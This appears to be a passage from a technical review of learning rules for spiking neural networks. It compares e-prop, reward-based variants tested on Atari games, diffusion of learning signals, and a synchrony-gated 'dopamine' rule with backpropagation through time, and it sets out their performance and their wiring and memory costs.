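The cue-counting task is the same T-maze task that SpikePropamine later used. Each trial lasted 2.25 seconds, with the cues in the first 1.05 seconds. In the version that Bellec and colleagues analysed in detail, a teacher gave the correct answer at the end, so the learning signal was zero until the last 0.15 seconds. E-prop matched the performance of backpropagation through time but took somewhat longer. The network could also learn the task from reward alone. Networks without adaptive neurons failed even with backpropagation through time.

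E-prop succeeds here because the slow traces still contain information about the cues when the error arrives. But it loses the information that passes through other neurons. Bellec and colleagues showed this by placing extra layers of ordinary spiking neurons between the recurrent network and its output. Backpropagation through time could still learn the task, but e-prop with copied output weights could not, because the neurons that had to count the cues no longer connected directly to the output and so got no learning signal.

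Random feedback can reach neurons without such a connection. Bellec and colleagues knew of no task on which it performed much worse than backpropagation in a recurrent network. But they expected it to perform much worse in deep feedforward networks on difficult image tasks, where similar methods had already failed.

Bellec and colleagues also tested e-prop on speech recognition, using recordings of 630 speakers. In the easier task, a network of 800 neurons had to classify each 10-millisecond slice as one of 61 speech sounds. In the harder task, a network of 2,400 neurons had to produce the sequence of sounds in a whole sentence. E-prop came close to backpropagation through time on both. The comparison also included networks in which every neuron received the same learning signal, and Bellec and colleagues cite it in support of tailoring signals to their target neurons. They note that dopamine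 signals in the brain also differ between groups of target cells, so a single broadcast number simplifies the biology too.

### From labelled answers to reward

An agent that learns from reward has no target output. In the reward-based version of e-prop, L instead depends on how the action the agent took differed from the probabilities the network had proposed, much like the factor A − p in Chung and Kozma's agent. The weight change is

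Δw = −ηδ F(Le)

where δ is the TD error and F is a running sum in which older terms shrink by the discount factor γ at each step. Every neuron receives the same δ, while L gives each one its own share of responsibility for the action. Earlier rules, such as TD-STDP, multiply δ by the trace alone. Bellec and colleagues attribute their limited power to the noise in the resulting gradient estimates.

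They tested the rule on two Atari video games. In Pong, a spiking convolutional network processed the screen pixels one frame at a time, and a recurrent network of 400 spiking neurons chose the paddle's movements. This task is much harder than the simplified Pong on the BrainScaleS 2 chip, where the input directly gave the ball's column. The agent reached a competitive score, averaged over five runs. In Fishing Derby, which requires more memory of past events, it matched standard deep reinforcement learning with LSTMs.

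Deep reinforcement learning agents usually need a store of past experience or many copies learning in parallel to keep training stable. The e-prop agent used neither. Instead, it started with short episodes and a high learning rate, then lengthened the episodes and lowered the rate. Bellec and colleagues conjecture that similar rules could solve most tasks that online actor-critic methods can, but results from two games are limited evidence for this.

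### Feedback that spreads to neighbours

E-prop's learning signals need wiring from the outputs to the neurons. Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion of Neuromodulators for Temporal Credit Assignment*, asked whether a network could manage with a tenth of these feedback connections if the signal spread through space like a chemical. They placed spiking neurons on a grid and let each learning signal leak to the eight surrounding positions. The total signal C at neuron j is

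Cⱼ(t) = direct feedback + (k/9) Σ Cᵢ(t−1)

The sum covers the neuron and its eight neighbours, and k is the share of the signal that survives each step. With k = 0.75, a signal of 1 at one neuron becomes 0.083 at each of the nine positions one millisecond later. After ten steps, about 6 per cent of the total is left. The signal therefore acts only briefly and mostly within a few cells of its source. The weights change as in e-prop, except that L is replaced by C, which is defined with the opposite sign.

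The experiments compared e-prop with and without diffusion and backpropagation through time, over 20 runs each:

| Task | Network | When the error arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Produce a two-second wave made of five sine waves | 400 neurons | At every step |
| Decide whether two cues, 0.7 seconds apart, are the same | 100 neurons | At the end |
| Decide which side had more of seven cues, after a one-second delay | 100 neurons | At the end |

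Diffusion improved e-prop on all three tasks and narrowed the gap to backpropagation through time, but did not close it. Values of k from 0.25 to 0.9 gave similar results.

Part of the improvement comes from neurons that receive no direct error and so can't learn from the task error at all without diffusion. With one output and a tenth of the feedback connections, these make up 90 per cent of the neurons. With two outputs, they make up about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent.

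The benefit was similar in networks with random connections, where neighbours on the grid are no more likely than other neurons to be connected. This suggests that a neuron doesn't need a signal from cells with a related function, and that almost any consistent feedback may be better than none, as with random feedback weights. The experiments did not include e-prop with a full set of random feedback connections, so it is unclear how much of the missing wiring diffusion can replace. In all three tasks, a teacher also supplied the correct output. Diffusion here spreads learning to neurons that would otherwise miss it, whereas Velez and Clune used diffusing modulators to confine learning to one part of a network.

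### When "dopamine" means the training loss

Other researchers add a local rule to backpropagation instead of replacing it. Tian, Tensingh and colleagues (2025), in *Synchrony-Gated Plasticity with Dopamine Modulation for Spiking Neural Networks*, trained spiking transformers to classify images with surrogate gradients. After each ordinary update, they made a small extra change to the weights in two late parts of the network:

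Δw = G g [A₊λ − A₋(1 − λ)]

λ is 1 if the sending and receiving channels both fired during the presentation of an image, and 0 otherwise. The factor g is largest when their first spikes came close together, in either order. A₊ and A₋ set the amounts of strengthening and weakening, and the network averages the changes over a batch of images.

G is the part that Tian and colleagues call dopamine. For the first 100 or so passes through the training data, the program only records how synchronous the network's activity is in each batch and how large the loss is. It then sets

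G = 1 + k(S − μ)/s

where S is the synchrony of the current batch, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation from the recording phase, and k is the correlation between synchrony and loss with its sign reversed. G always stays between 0 and 2. If k is 0.3, a batch with synchrony one standard deviation above the mean gets G = 1.3, and one equally far below it gets 0.7.

The tasks are supervised, with a correct label for every image, and involve no agent, reward or reward prediction error. The "dopamine" is a gain fitted to the training loss, and after the recording phase it depends only on synchrony. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that using the loss makes the rule less biologically realistic.

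The table gives accuracy in per cent. The results with the extra rule are means of five runs.

| Images | Backpropagation only | With synchrony rule, G = 1 | With variable G |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.95 | 96.15 | 96.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.73 | 79.26 | 79.48 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 84.4 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| ImageNet | 78.77 | 79.12 | 79.29 |

Most of the small gain comes from the synchrony rule. The variable G adds at most 0.22 percentage points, less than the standard deviation between runs. On CIFAR10-DVS, a set of recordings from a camera that registers changes in brightness, synchrony hardly varied between batches, so G stayed close to 1. Tian and colleagues quote a gain of 0.99 points on CIFAR-100, but the gain averaged over five runs is 0.75.

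G may help more with stability. In one test with strong local updates, training diverged without G but reached 79.21 per cent with it. When Tian and colleagues applied the rule to an early layer, training diverged with or without G. Nearly all the learning in these networks comes from backpropagation, so the results do not show how well a broadcast signal could work on its own.

### Comparing rules under the same conditions

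Learning rules are hard to compare across studies because networks, data and tuning differ. *NeuroTrain* (Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues, 2026) presents an open framework that runs many rules in the same software. It also classifies rules by two kinds of locality. A rule is local in time if it needs only present activity and a limited internal record, such as a trace. It is local in space if it needs only information available at the synapse and, at most, a global signal that does not delay updates.

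| Method | Local in time | Local in space |
|---|---|---|
| R-STDP | Yes | Yes |
| E-prop | Yes | No |
| Backpropagation through time | No | No |

In Caviglia and colleagues' survey, methods lower in this table perform better. R-STDP has worked only in shallow networks on simple tasks, while surrogate-gradient methods have the best results on complex ones. In reinforcement learning, the survey describes a spiking network trained with surrogate gradients that performed competitively on 17 Atari games, compared with two for e-prop.

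Other rules also give each hidden layer its own error. Some attach a small classifier to each layer, which adds parameters and can lead early layers to learn features that later layers cannot use. Others send the correct label directly to every layer through random connections, so no layer has to wait for the output. An agent that learns from reward cannot use the second method because it has no label to send.

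The NeuroTrain benchmark covers eight image, gesture and sound datasets and three types of network. Each experiment had 20 passes through the training data and ten attempts at tuning the settings, and all the experiments together took about 850 GPU hours. The comparison was not fully equal, because e-prop ran on a recurrent network with one hidden layer wherever the design had several. Caviglia and colleagues do not present the results as a ranking. All eight datasets are classification tasks, so the benchmark cannot show how R-STDP or reward-based e-prop compares with backpropagation when an agent learns from reward.

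A local rule can come close to backpropagation through time when each neuron receives a separate signal, although it learns more slowly. The evidence for this comes from recurrent networks whose neurons connect directly to the output. Deep networks are still the main difficulty, and no study has shown that one broadcast number can train them as efficiently as backpropagation.

### The price in wiring and memory

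A recurrent network of 1,000 neurons, all connected to one another, has about a million connections. If it has ten outputs and runs for 2,000 time steps, the approximate requirements for learning are:

| Method | Feedback to the neurons | Values to store |
|---|---|---|
| One broadcast signal with traces | One shared number | 1 million traces |
| E-prop | 10,000 connections | At least 1 million traces |
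| E-prop with a tenth of the feedback, plus diffusion | 1,000 connections | At least 1 million traces and 1,000 local concentrations |
| Backpropagation through time | A backward pass through the whole network | At least 2 million neuron states |

In this example, e-prop needs 10,000 feedback connections, only 1 per cent of the network's total. Diffusion reduces this to 0.1 per cent, but performance would then probably fall short of backpropagation through time. Adaptive neurons need a second value at each synapse for the slow part of the trace.

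Real-time recurrent learning, an older method, calculates the exact gradient while the network runs, without a backward pass. But it takes on the order of n⁴ operations per step for n neurons, or a trillion for a network of 1,000 neurons. E-prop takes on the order of n², or a million, about the same as simulating the network.

E-prop saves memory only when a task is long enough. Its traces take the same space however long the task lasts, while the record for backpropagation grows with every step. In the fully connected network, the two need equal space at about 1,000 steps. At 200 steps, backpropagation needs only a fifth as much space as e-prop. If each neuron has 100 inputs instead of 1,000, e-prop needs a tenth as many traces and starts to save memory after about 100 steps.
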